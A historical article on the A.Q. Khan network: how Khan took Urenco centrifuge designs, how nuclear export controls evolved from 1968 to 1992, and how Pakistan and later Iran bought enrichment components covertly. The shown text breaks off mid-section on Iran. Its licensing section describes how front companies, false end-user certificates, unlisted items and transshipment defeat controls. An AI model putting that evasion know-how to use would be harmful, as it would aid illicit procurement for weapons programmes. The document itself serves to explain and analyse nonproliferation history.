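# The A.Q. Khan network and covert nuclear procurement under export controls

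## Nuclear export controls and what a covert buyer needs

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied designs for Urenco's machines, left for Pakistan in 1975 and ran an enrichment programme there that secretly bought much of its equipment from European firms. The programme made the material for Pakistan's first nuclear bomb. Khan later sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

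The selling countries had export controls, national rules that require a government licence before listed goods or knowledge may leave the country. But for most of the years in which Khan was buying for Pakistan, much of what he needed was not on any list that the supplier countries shared.

### Why enrichment is the hard step

Producing the explosive material is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp wrote in Physics Today (2008). A state can run a reactor and extract plutonium from the used fuel, a step known as reprocessing, or it can enrich uranium. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need only a modest increase. The practical minimum for a warhead is about 80 percent, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of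 Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*.

The two forms of uranium are chemically the same, so ordinary chemistry will not separate them. But they differ slightly in weight, and a gas centrifuge, a hollow tube that spins very fast about its own axis, exploits that difference. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier molecules press harder towards the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the original gas and the other slightly poorer.

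A single centrifuge enriches very little uranium, and only slightly. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in series so that each stage further enriches the gas from the one before, and in parallel so that the plant produces a useful quantity. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Libya's main order with Khan's suppliers, placed in 2000, was for 10,000 machines. An order that size requires at least 10,000 of every component, all made to a high standard, because a rotor that loses its balance at full speed will crash.

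Among enrichment methods, centrifuges are well suited to a secret programme. A centrifuge plant uses about as much electricity per square metre as a restaurant, roughly a sixtieth of what the older gaseous-diffusion method uses, and can look like any other factory from outside. Owning centrifuges also proves little about a government's intent, because a country with a reactor, or plans for one, has a credible civilian reason to want them. Yet Wood, Glaser and Kemp note that a plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

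Other industries routinely buy much of the equipment such a plant needs, including pumps, pressure gauges and the precision machine tools used to make rotors. Export officials call these dual-use goods, meaning items with civilian uses that can also serve a weapons programme. (Acton warns that specialists also apply the term to plutonium and enriched uranium themselves, in a different and confusing sense.) The buyer also needs people. Wood and his co-authors write that Iraq's centrifuge programme floundered after its start in 1987 until several disaffected German engineers helped. Part of such people's contribution is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from drawings and manuals.

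A covert buyer needs designs, some parts used only in centrifuges, a larger number of industrial goods that also have other uses, and help from experienced people. Governments first controlled the parts with an obvious nuclear purpose, and did not agree on controls for the industrial goods until 1992.

### How the control lists grew, 1968 to 1992

The modern system starts with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cannot physically stop a diversion. Acton likens them to a burglar alarm because they deter by the threat of early exposure.

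The treaty also restricts sellers. Under Article III.2, parties may not supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide what it covered. The IAEA published their list in September 1974. Members called it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty also had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, and not to pass them on to another state outside the treaty without the same safeguards.

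Two features of this list helped a buyer like Khan. The treaty's wording excluded dual-use goods, since a vacuum pump built for general industry is not "especially designed" for uranium, even if it ends up in an enrichment plant. The list also had little detail on centrifuges for a long time. According to the Zangger Committee's own summary (2026), it gained a few items of isotope-separation equipment in December 1978 and further detail on gas centrifuges only in February 1984.

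India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, a few months before the trigger list appeared. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, decided to bring the main suppliers together. The Zangger Committee was unsuitable because France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and was not a member. Article III also covered equipment but did not mention technology, meaning designs and know-how, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

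The new body became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of supplier states that agrees common export guidelines. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and by 1977 there were fifteen. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978, also covered technology and applied to exports to any state without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the NPT. A buyer's government had to accept safeguards on its imports, protect them physically and give assurances that they would not be used in nuclear explosives. Suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines were not binding under international law, so each member had to write them into its national rules and enforce those rules.

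The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear sites to inspection and not just the imported one. Several members wanted this requirement, but France would not agree. The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, then known as "grey areas", which members discussed without seriously attempting to agree on a common list. The full group then did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

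Accounts of why it stopped differ. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British archives, attributes it to the French position on full-scope safeguards and to the Carter administration, which cared most about reprocessing and moved that argument to another forum. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, blames commercial interest, saying some suppliers did not want conditions stricter than those of 1977. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the meetings of both decades and chaired the one in 1992, was well placed to judge, but he offers this as his opinion. Stewart draws on records from the time, in which French officials worry about how developing countries would react to the suppliers "ganging up" again. Both explanations could be true, but of different governments.

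Without a forum, controls on dual-use goods spread slowly and unevenly from country to country. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated them much sooner if it had kept meeting. He may be right, but the archival records he uses also show that French officials were anxious to avoid anything like CoCom, the Western system of embargoes on the Soviet bloc. Because the group worked by consensus, France could have blocked an agreement.

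Purchases by Iraqi agents in Europe during the 1980s made intelligence analysts suspicious, but the scale of the nuclear programme in Iraq, a party to the NPT, became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors could look for it. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, which does not mention Iraq by name, a large part of the effort had gone into buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the trigger list. The trigger list had made the finished items hard to buy but had not restricted the tools and materials for making them.

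Twenty-six governments met in The Hague in March 1991. A year later, in Warsaw, the group adopted a second set of guidelines with a list of some 65 dual-use items, and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply. The suppliers already knew of the problem before the Gulf War, but the war created the political support for new rules. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that drafted the dual-use rules, said afterwards that the problem "was not suddenly discovered", and Strulak recalls a common view forming towards the end of 1990. When the new rules took effect on 1 January 1993, Pakistan already had its enrichment plant and Iran had held centrifuge drawings from Khan's suppliers for more than five years.

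### How a licence works, and where it fails

Each government decides on export applications under its own rules, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *About the NSG*. No international office issues licenses. A hypothetical order shows how the procedure works and where a covert buyer can defeat it.

Suppose that a government's secret programme needs two hundred large bakery ovens. Only a few countries make them, and those countries have put them on their control lists. A manufacturer that receives an order must apply to its own government for a licence, stating what the goods are, who is buying them and where they are going. The application includes an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Officials then judge the risk. Strulak writes that under the 1992 guidelines a supplier should refuse a listed item if the buyer means it for nuclear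 explosives or for a plant outside safeguards, if the danger of diversion is unacceptable, or if the sale would work against the aim of preventing proliferation. A government that refuses also notifies the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply order from a manufacturer in another member country.

An order in the programme's own name would fail at once, so the programme uses a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real customer. Here the front is a catering company with an office and a letterhead but no kitchens. Its certificate says that a hotel chain will bake bread in the ovens. The official who reads it finds the buyer believable and the purpose respectable, and nothing in the papers shows that the statement is false. The lie will be discovered only if someone checks on the hotel chain or an intelligence service already knows the company.

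The licence is approved and the ovens sail to a port in the hotel's country, where a freight agent loads them onto a second ship bound for the programme. Moving goods through an intermediate port or country on the way to their final destination is called transshipment. Most transshipment is ordinary trade, so covert shipments are hard to pick out. The exporting government may have made the buyer promise not to re-export the ovens, but that won't stop a buyer who plans to break the promise, and the ovens are now under another country's customs law.

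Perhaps, though, the programme can use a plainer oven that is not on the list. Then the manufacturer needs no licence and nobody examines the sale. A catch-all clause lets a government stop the export of an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapons programme. But the clause only helps if something makes an official suspicious of an order for plain ovens. The NSG did not add a catch-all clause to its guidelines until 2004.

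The programme can also buy from a manufacturer in a country that does not control ovens of any kind, in which case it needs no false papers. This gap was substantial for real goods. Twenty-seven governments adopted the dual-use list in 1992, while Acton cites an estimate, made many years later, that about 110 states have some ability to make the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use. Many of those states can surely make only a few of the components, but the difference still leaves a determined buyer many possible suppliers.

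Some officials were careless, but these failures also reflect the difficulty of controlling goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Stewart quotes a British official who wrote in January 1979 about goods "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field". The official reasoned that treating every such export as suspect would badly hurt British trade, but that if the government accepted any reasonable statement of use, some of the goods would end up in the wrong place. No wording of the control list removes that choice, because legitimate customers and covert nuclear programmes buy the same pumps.

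### Did the controls create the hidden trade?

Export controls may have pushed nuclear buying into hidden or less controlled channels by closing the open ones, an effect called displacement. On this view, a state that could no longer order what it wanted openly turned to front companies, unlisted parts and eventually a private seller such as Khan. Strulak's account supports at least part of this claim, since he describes states turning to dual-use technology to get around the controls on nuclear equipment.

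A government that is secretly building a bomb has reason to disguise its orders whatever the licensing rules are, because a large purchase of the right goods reveals its work to foreign intelligence services. Kemp goes further and argues that controls cannot stop centrifuges in any case. Hiding caused by controls and hiding for secrecy alone can look identical in a shipping document, so distinguishing them depends mostly on the order of events. If controls caused the hiding, buyers should have ordered under their own names while the goods were unrestricted, then changed their methods after a refusal or a new rule. Controls were at most part of the reason if buyers used false end users and roundabout routes before any supplier had restricted the goods.

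## Pakistan: buying an enrichment plant in parts, 1974 to 1990

Pakistan first tried to get material for a bomb from a plant it ordered openly. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then president, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971. In 1973 his government opened talks with a French firm about a plutonium reprocessing plant. In 1975 Pakistani officials also began buying equipment for uranium enrichment, a piece at a time and without admitting what it was for. They pursued both efforts until France withdrew in 1978. The secret buying had begun three years before that, so France's withdrawal can't have prompted it.

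### The French reprocessing plant

American analysts assumed for years that plutonium was Pakistan's only route to a weapon. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) reports that in August 1974 they thought a Pakistani bomb unlikely before 1980, and that in December 1975 they moved the date to 1978, assuming Pakistan would have the French plant. They mentioned centrifuges in the 1974 estimate but thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without the United States noticing. However, in a report also published by the National Security Archive, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could covertly build a small one.

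Jimmy Carter's administration tried to stop the French sale. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, the acting Secretary of State, proposed offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid and reactor fuel in exchange for giving up the plant. Carter disliked much of the package, and the Pakistani army overthrew Bhutto in July. That September the administration cut off development aid without announcing it.

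French officials, who had doubts of their own, suggested changing the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that was useless for weapons. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's new military ruler, refused, which convinced them that he wanted a bomb. By the end of May 1978 President Giscard d'Estaing had decided against the sale. Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

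After losing the one seller it had dealt with openly, Pakistan appears to have turned quietly to others. In September an official at the French presidency told American diplomats that Pakistan meant to finish the plant alone and had looked for the technology in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The search achieved little, and the site at Chashma remained an unfinished shell for decades.

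### Khan at the centrifuge works

By then Pakistan had the designs for the uranium route. Khan had studied metallurgy in Delft and Leuven, and in May 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor laboratory for Urenco's Dutch partner, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). The Dutch security check was light. Khan filled out a questionnaire and claimed that he would soon become a Dutch citizen, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Within a week of starting work, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo with his employers' consent but without official clearance, and he went back many times.

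*Part 1*, the first in a series of posts about Khan based on archive documents, discusses a British government file that gives more detail. Khan's clearance did not cover papers classified above "restricted", but his managers gave him secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding. The treaty that set up Urenco required Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands all to approve a foreigner's access to such material. A security officer who failed to inform their joint commission later had to retire.

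Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo. He also spent several days in an area called the "brain box", and a witness saw him carrying a writing pad in the production facilities. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him, and staff received offers of trips to Pakistan. At the time, he denied passing on any documents.

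It is uncertain whether Khan took the job in order to spy. *Part 1* finds no sign in the file that he did, and suggests that India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have changed his mind, but it warns against relying on a single document. The dates in Laufer fit this reading. Khan wrote to Bhutto in September 1974 to offer his services, and his 16 days with the German designs came late that year, so he had probably chosen to help Pakistan before he read the most sensitive papers. But Laufer also writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked technical questions unrelated to his own projects. The British file mentions no concern before 1975, perhaps because the Dutch had not told their British colleagues.

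In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan's buyers now knew which firms could already make the parts. Khan kept writing to Urenco staff and contractors, sometimes through other people, to ask for more information. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory and control of the enrichment programme.

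### Why nobody stopped him

According to the National Security Archive, the Dutch were perhaps better placed than anyone to stop Khan in 1975 because they already suspected him of spying, but he changed jobs and then left the country. Officials had assumed that anyone with a security clearance could be trusted with technology useful for making weapons, although the vetting was not designed to judge that risk. They may also not yet have seen Pakistan as likely to build a bomb.

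Laufer reports a more damaging explanation, that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that the Americans could keep watching him. He gives no source and dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan already lived in Pakistan. If true, this would explain why Khan could visit the Netherlands safely in those years, but not how he got away in 1975. A simpler explanation for the visits, according to the British file, is that the Dutch did not understand how serious his actions were until 1979.

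Britain, a partner in Urenco, learned of the breach late. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell her government, according to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record. She replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials there had understood the significance of Khan's activities.

The working party's report dates from 1979, but in 1980 the Dutch parliament discussed only an adapted version. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, whose title calls this public version heavily sanitised, describes its findings. The investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign power, but they thought it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him. Ministries released the original on 22 December 2005 as the Bos working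 group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, a secret report of July 1979 noted that Khan had access to the 4-M, a centrifuge then under development, but the public version left this out. Members of parliament in 1980 therefore had an incomplete picture of what Khan could have taken. Experts see similarities between the 4-M and parts of the P-1, Pakistan's first centrifuge type, which has an aluminium rotor, but Laufer traces the P-1 to a German design.

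The prosecution failed too. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Judges overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not renew the charges, since they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there. By 2005 the criminal file had gone missing from the Amsterdam courts, and the Dutch archive inspectorate investigated its whereabouts in *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005).

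The affair led the Dutch government to revise its export list. According to Hansard, Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told parliament that the Dutch were preparing a new list of nuclear items and planned to add printed matter and other documents about the technology of listed goods. This suggests that the old list had not clearly covered drawings such as Khan's.

### Components instead of a plant

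Pakistan could not have bought a centrifuge plant openly and kept it free of inspection. American officials had worked with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 to keep the technology secret, according to *Maintain Impediments*, a paper on the Carter administration's response. Pakistan had also stayed outside the NPT, so any supplier that followed the trigger list would have demanded safeguards. But most of the items that went into such a plant were on no list, and Pakistan's agents could order them separately.

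Pakistan's buyers dealt with hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Scientists and military officers posted to Pakistan's embassies as diplomats did much of the buying. Khan also tried to recruit dozens of Pakistani scientists living abroad, who could supply tacit knowledge that Pakistan could not order from a catalogue. In letters of 1978 and 1979 to one of them, an engineer in Canada, he described the enrichment work as a project of national importance.

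Pakistan began buying parts before Khan left FDO. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with high-frequency electricity. Many later orders went to Dutch firms that Khan knew.

One of these was Van Doorne Transmissie, in Tilburg, which supplied Pakistan with 6,200 hard steel tubes for centrifuge casings in 1976. The firm's name became public only in 1980, when a law student published it in a university newspaper, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington. The order came through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn. Van Doorne had no export licence, and it kept shipping after the Dutch economics ministry had warned it orally and in writing to stop. A spokesman said exports ended when customs officers in Amsterdam found that a shipping document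 did not match the contents of the cases. The ministry later reprimanded the customs service for negligence.

The manager argued that the firm had acted openly and that the tubes were common goods, available anywhere. C.F. Bouvey, an official at the ministry, admitted that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, although he expected traders to recognise goods with possible nuclear uses and apply for one. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the firm knew what the tubes were for. The order came from an embassy, so the buyer's nationality was known, but the purpose of the tubes was hidden.

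### The inverters, 1977 to 1978

British officials found out in 1977 that Pakistan had bought inverters from Emerson Electric, an American company with operations in Britain, and was trying to buy more. That date comes from *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), an extract from a Foreign Office file describing a New York Times report. The National Security Archive dates the discovery to 1978 and credits British customs officials, who had noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. Officials may have known of the first order well before they understood its significance. According to the Wilson Center, it took some time for anyone to take the problem seriously enough to act, and by then it was too late to stop a shipment.

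American analysts were further behind. A CIA study completed on 26 April 1978 concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. The study did not consider enrichment, although by Laufer's dating Khan's laboratory had enriched uranium for the first time on 4 April.

By 1 November 1978 the British government had announced in a trade department journal that it was banning inverter exports, and had asked other suppliers to take parallel steps. It told them that the suppliers' list had a "potentially serious loophole" because it covered only specifically nuclear goods. British officials had already halted one sale that Pakistan had arranged through an intermediary. They judged from the piecemeal orders for inverters of particular specifications that Pakistan was probably assembling an enrichment plant outside safeguards. But Pakistan already had the earlier inverters,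 and its engineers soon learned to copy them and make their own.

### Which came first, secrecy or controls

The main dates fall in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Pakistan opens talks with a French firm about a reprocessing plant |
| May 1974 | India tests a nuclear device |
| September 1974 | The IAEA publishes the trigger list, which leaves out dual-use goods |
| August 1975 | A Pakistani embassy official seeks inverters from a Dutch company |
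| December 1975 | Khan leaves the Netherlands for Pakistan |
| 1976 | Van Doorne supplies 6,200 steel tubes |
| February 1978 | The IAEA publishes the NSG guidelines, which also leave out dual-use goods |
| May 1978 | American officials learn that France has decided against the reprocessing sale |
| August 1978 | Pakistan announces the end of the French deal |
| By November 1978 | Britain announces a ban on inverter exports |

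Pakistan's buyers were concealing the purpose of goods that they could still buy legally, most likely because stating the real purpose would have revealed a bomb programme. France's withdrawal cannot have started the covert buying, because the French deal was still alive in August 1975 and remained so for nearly three more years. The NSG guidelines cannot have started it either, because they appeared two and a half years after the first approach for inverters and did not cover them. The buyers had also used an intermediary in the halted British sale before the ban.

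This conclusion has limits. Suppliers were becoming more careful after India's test, so Bhutto's officials may have expected refusals and may have started hiding their purpose before any came. Pakistan also bought parts in the first place partly because centrifuge designs were secret and listed equipment came with safeguards. So restrictions on complete plants influenced what Pakistan bought, but controls on dual-use goods came too late to explain why it hid what the parts were for. The approaches in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid differ because the quiet search there followed the refusal.

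### The campaign against "gray area" sales

In November 1978 British and American diplomats began working secretly, case by case, to stop sales of dual-use, or "gray area", goods to Pakistan. While the British lobbied suppliers about inverters, the State Department sent twelve governments a formal diplomatic message, or démarche, about the unfinished Chashma plant. The message also mentioned the inverters and intelligence that Pakistan was designing a nuclear explosive.

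Most of the twelve agreed there was a problem. Canadian and Japanese officials were surprised to hear of it. The Dutch foreign minister cooperated fully, though he worried about complaints from developing countries that the NPT was discriminatory, and a senior Spanish official agreed to close every loophole. Swedish officials doubted that they could easily control goods not on the NSG list.

West Germany gave American officials the least help. One of its diplomats doubted that Pakistan wanted to finish the plant, feared headlines about a nuclear boycott and insisted that German controls were more than adequate. But Pakistan had already made significant dual-use purchases in West Germany. The West German government was also reluctant to risk export business, and American officials had to approach it repeatedly.

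They avoided approaching Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, which might have been able to make inverters but had nuclear ambitions of their own and might have warned Pakistan. British officials would not approach the Soviet Union, although it belonged to the NSG, because they were unsure whether it cared more about non-proliferation or about its relations with Pakistan.

The worst misjudgement was the State Department's belief that China would not help Pakistan build a bomb. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), which draws on a newspaper investigation, Khan had already met leading Chinese nuclear officials at Mao Zedong's funeral in September 1976. Pakistanis then helped China with its enrichment work, and China provided uranium hexafluoride gas, an exchange that no agreement among Western suppliers could have stopped.

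By August 1981, the United States had sent about 300 démarches to governments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), listed the results that month. Diplomats had blocked centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and centrifuge bellows from France, although 1,000 bellows got through. West Germany had stopped exports of inverters, zirconium tubes and tritium targets after a series of requests. ACDA claimed that tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years.

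That figure is plausible but hard to confirm, and it comes from an agency that helped prepare the démarches. In January 1979 an intelligence report had concluded that supplier controls could "marginally complicate" the programme, because Pakistan had probably obtained all the critical technology. That winter, analysts thought Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, but more likely in 1984. The National Security Archive, citing the physicist David Albright, writes that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983; Laufer says the mid-1980s. If Albright is right, Pakistan had the material about as early as analysts had thought possible when the campaign had barely begun. The dates show no clear sign of a two-year delay, but they do not disprove ACDA's claim, because the analysts may already have allowed for tighter controls.

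Williamson's stated aim was to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers, not to stop the programme outright. The démarches were meant to force Pakistan to make parts it would rather have bought. This could slow the work and raise its cost, but foreign governments could no longer deny Pakistan a part once it had learned to make it.

### Aid and the war in Afghanistan

American pressure on Pakistan itself did not last. In January 1979 the US ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information ridiculous and invited American experts to inspect any site they liked, but his foreign ministry then refused to let them in. On 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid under the Symington amendment, a 1976 law against helping countries that acquired enrichment technology without safeguards. When Carter's envoy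 Gerard Smith asked European governments that November to take a harder line, he found little enthusiasm. French officials thought they had done enough by cancelling the reprocessing plant, and the British thought the solution lay with India.

The following month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". CIA analysts reported that by April 1980 Pakistani officials believed Washington had resigned itself to their having a nuclear weapons capability. In 1981 Congress gave Pakistan a five-year waiver from the Symington amendment. The waiver allowed aid to continue while Pakistan enriched uranium, but aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb.

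American officials still tried to obstruct the purchases, partly because publicity about them could endanger the aid. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in July 1982 Ronald Reagan's administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia in secret after intelligence agencies detected a rise in covert purchases. Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) reports that an ACDA official suspected the State Department had influenced the outcome of a Pakistani man's smuggling trial for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. State Department lawyers later denied such allegations.

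In 1985 Congress passed two further laws. The Solarz amendment required an end to aid if a recipient government or its agents illegally sought American goods for a nuclear weapon. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

### The Pervez case

In July 1987, American authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who ran a company called A.P. Enterprises. He had tried to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and maraging steel, a very strong steel suited to centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), he was working with Inam Ul-Haq, the head of Multinational Inc., a front company for Khan's laboratory.

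In 1985 Multinational had tried to buy aluminium tubes in West Germany, but German officials said that the goods had not left the country and that the firms now knew they needed a licence. Pakistan's methods had changed since the 1976 tube order. For the steel, its agents used a private company instead of an embassy and ordered bars instead of finished tubes. International controls covered tubes of maraging steel, but an exporter of plain bars needed a licence only if it had reason to know that they would be used for uranium enrichment. Whether the controls applied to the bars therefore depended on what the buyer said about their end use. The jury later convicted Pervez of making false statements about it.

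Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment. He argued that without a penalty Pakistan would go on building its bomb and lying about it. State Department officials replied that cutting aid would weaken Reagan at a critical stage of his talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, went to Islamabad in August. Zia told him that the steel had twenty or more uses and that Pervez had no connection with the government. Armacost answered that a gas centrifuge was the only apparent use for that grade. He also said the United States had information that Kahuta was enriching uranium above 90 percent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 percent.

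On 17 December 1987 the jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, including conspiracy and attempting to export beryllium without a licence. It did not convict him on the three bribery counts, possibly because his lawyers argued that undercover agents had entrapped him. On the same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Twelve days later Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that the procurement network could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding". On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it on security grounds.

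Reagan argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring nuclear explosives. The evidence was weak, since Pakistan had taken the aid and, according to American information, broken its promise on enrichment. Congress had set a condition in 1981 that Pakistan not conduct a nuclear test, and Pakistan held to it until 1998, but the aid was only one possible reason. The war in Afghanistan was the stronger argument for the waiver, and the administration was fairly open about putting it first.

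Ul-Haq had left the United States just before the arrest. Some journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned the Pakistanis. Armacost later told Zia that the department had alerted his government to an urgent problem, but the declassified papers do not show exactly what the alert said. Pervez later won the right to a new trial after a Supreme Court decision on entrapment. He pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison on 4 April 1990, having already served his time. By then Khan had reportedly been ordering twice as many centrifuge components as Pakistan needed, and the first of them had gone to Iran.

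## Iran: the first sales abroad

Khan's organisation needed little change to start selling abroad, because agents who bought for Pakistan could also buy for another government or pass on what Pakistan already had. Iran became its first customer in 1987.

### From buying to selling

According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Khan and his associates gradually added exports to their import business, partly for profit and partly to find more work for their foreign collaborators. The collaborators presumably did not want the orders to stop once Pakistan had enough machines. Khan also had used equipment to sell because Pakistan was starting to replace its P-1 centrifuges with the P-2, whose steel rotor spins faster and enriches more uranium.

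Khan had motives besides money. Albright and Hinderstein mention pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, he reportedly told Pakistani investigators that he wanted to support other Muslim countries and draw attention away from Pakistan's own programme. Drawing attention away made some sense in the late 1980s, when American officials were learning more about Pakistan's purchases every year.

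Few people could check what left Khan's laboratory. As late as 2004, Pakistan's export regulations exempted agencies of the Ministry of Defence, so a weapons programme under military leadership could avoid them. Accounts differ on how much Khan's superiors knew. In his televised confession of 2004, he said that no official had authorised the sales, but he has also alleged that several army chiefs knew of them. One of those he named, General Mirza Aslam Beg, denied knowing of any aid to Iran. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in December 1988, said that military officials and scientists approached her several times in the next two years, wanting to export nuclear technology. She recalled that the scientists believed "they could earn tons of money". She had adopted a policy against such exports.

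Khan had a reason to spread the blame, and Bhutto had a reason to distance herself from the sales. Pakistan reportedly signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1986, and Iranian scientists trained in Pakistan in 1988. Nobody outside the two governments knows the terms of the agreement. It would have given Khan's staff an innocent reason to meet Iranian officials, but it does not prove that Pakistan's leaders approved the centrifuge deal.

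### The 1987 offer

In January 2005 Iranian officials showed IAEA inspectors a handwritten page from 1987, which they described as the only surviving document on the scope of the offer. The inspectors never identified its author. Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005) treats the page as confirming an earlier Washington Post report that Khan's network had offered Iran help that year.

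According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the page listed a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, supporting equipment and a full workshop. It also mentioned the means to turn uranium gas back into metal and cast it. Most power reactors use uranium oxide fuel, so this capability had more to do with weapons than with electricity.

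Iran says it took only some components of one or two centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. It also received a 15-page document on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres, which Iranian officials say the network supplied on its own initiative. Iran bought several other items listed in the offer directly from other suppliers, so the offer may have been useful as a shopping list even for items Iran declined to buy from its author.

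The purchase had approval from the top of the government. On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister that the activities "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2007). Iranian officials say that only three researchers studied the P-1 until 1993 and that they never asked the network for technical help. Inspectors found nothing inconsistent with this, though they relied largely on interviews and on papers that Iran gave them.

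### Five hundred used machines

The network returned in 1993 and, by Iran's account, approached an Iranian company unprompted. According to a letter read to the IAEA's board in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, a "high authority" then ruled that only the AEOI could negotiate. The IAEA could not confirm who had initiated the contact.

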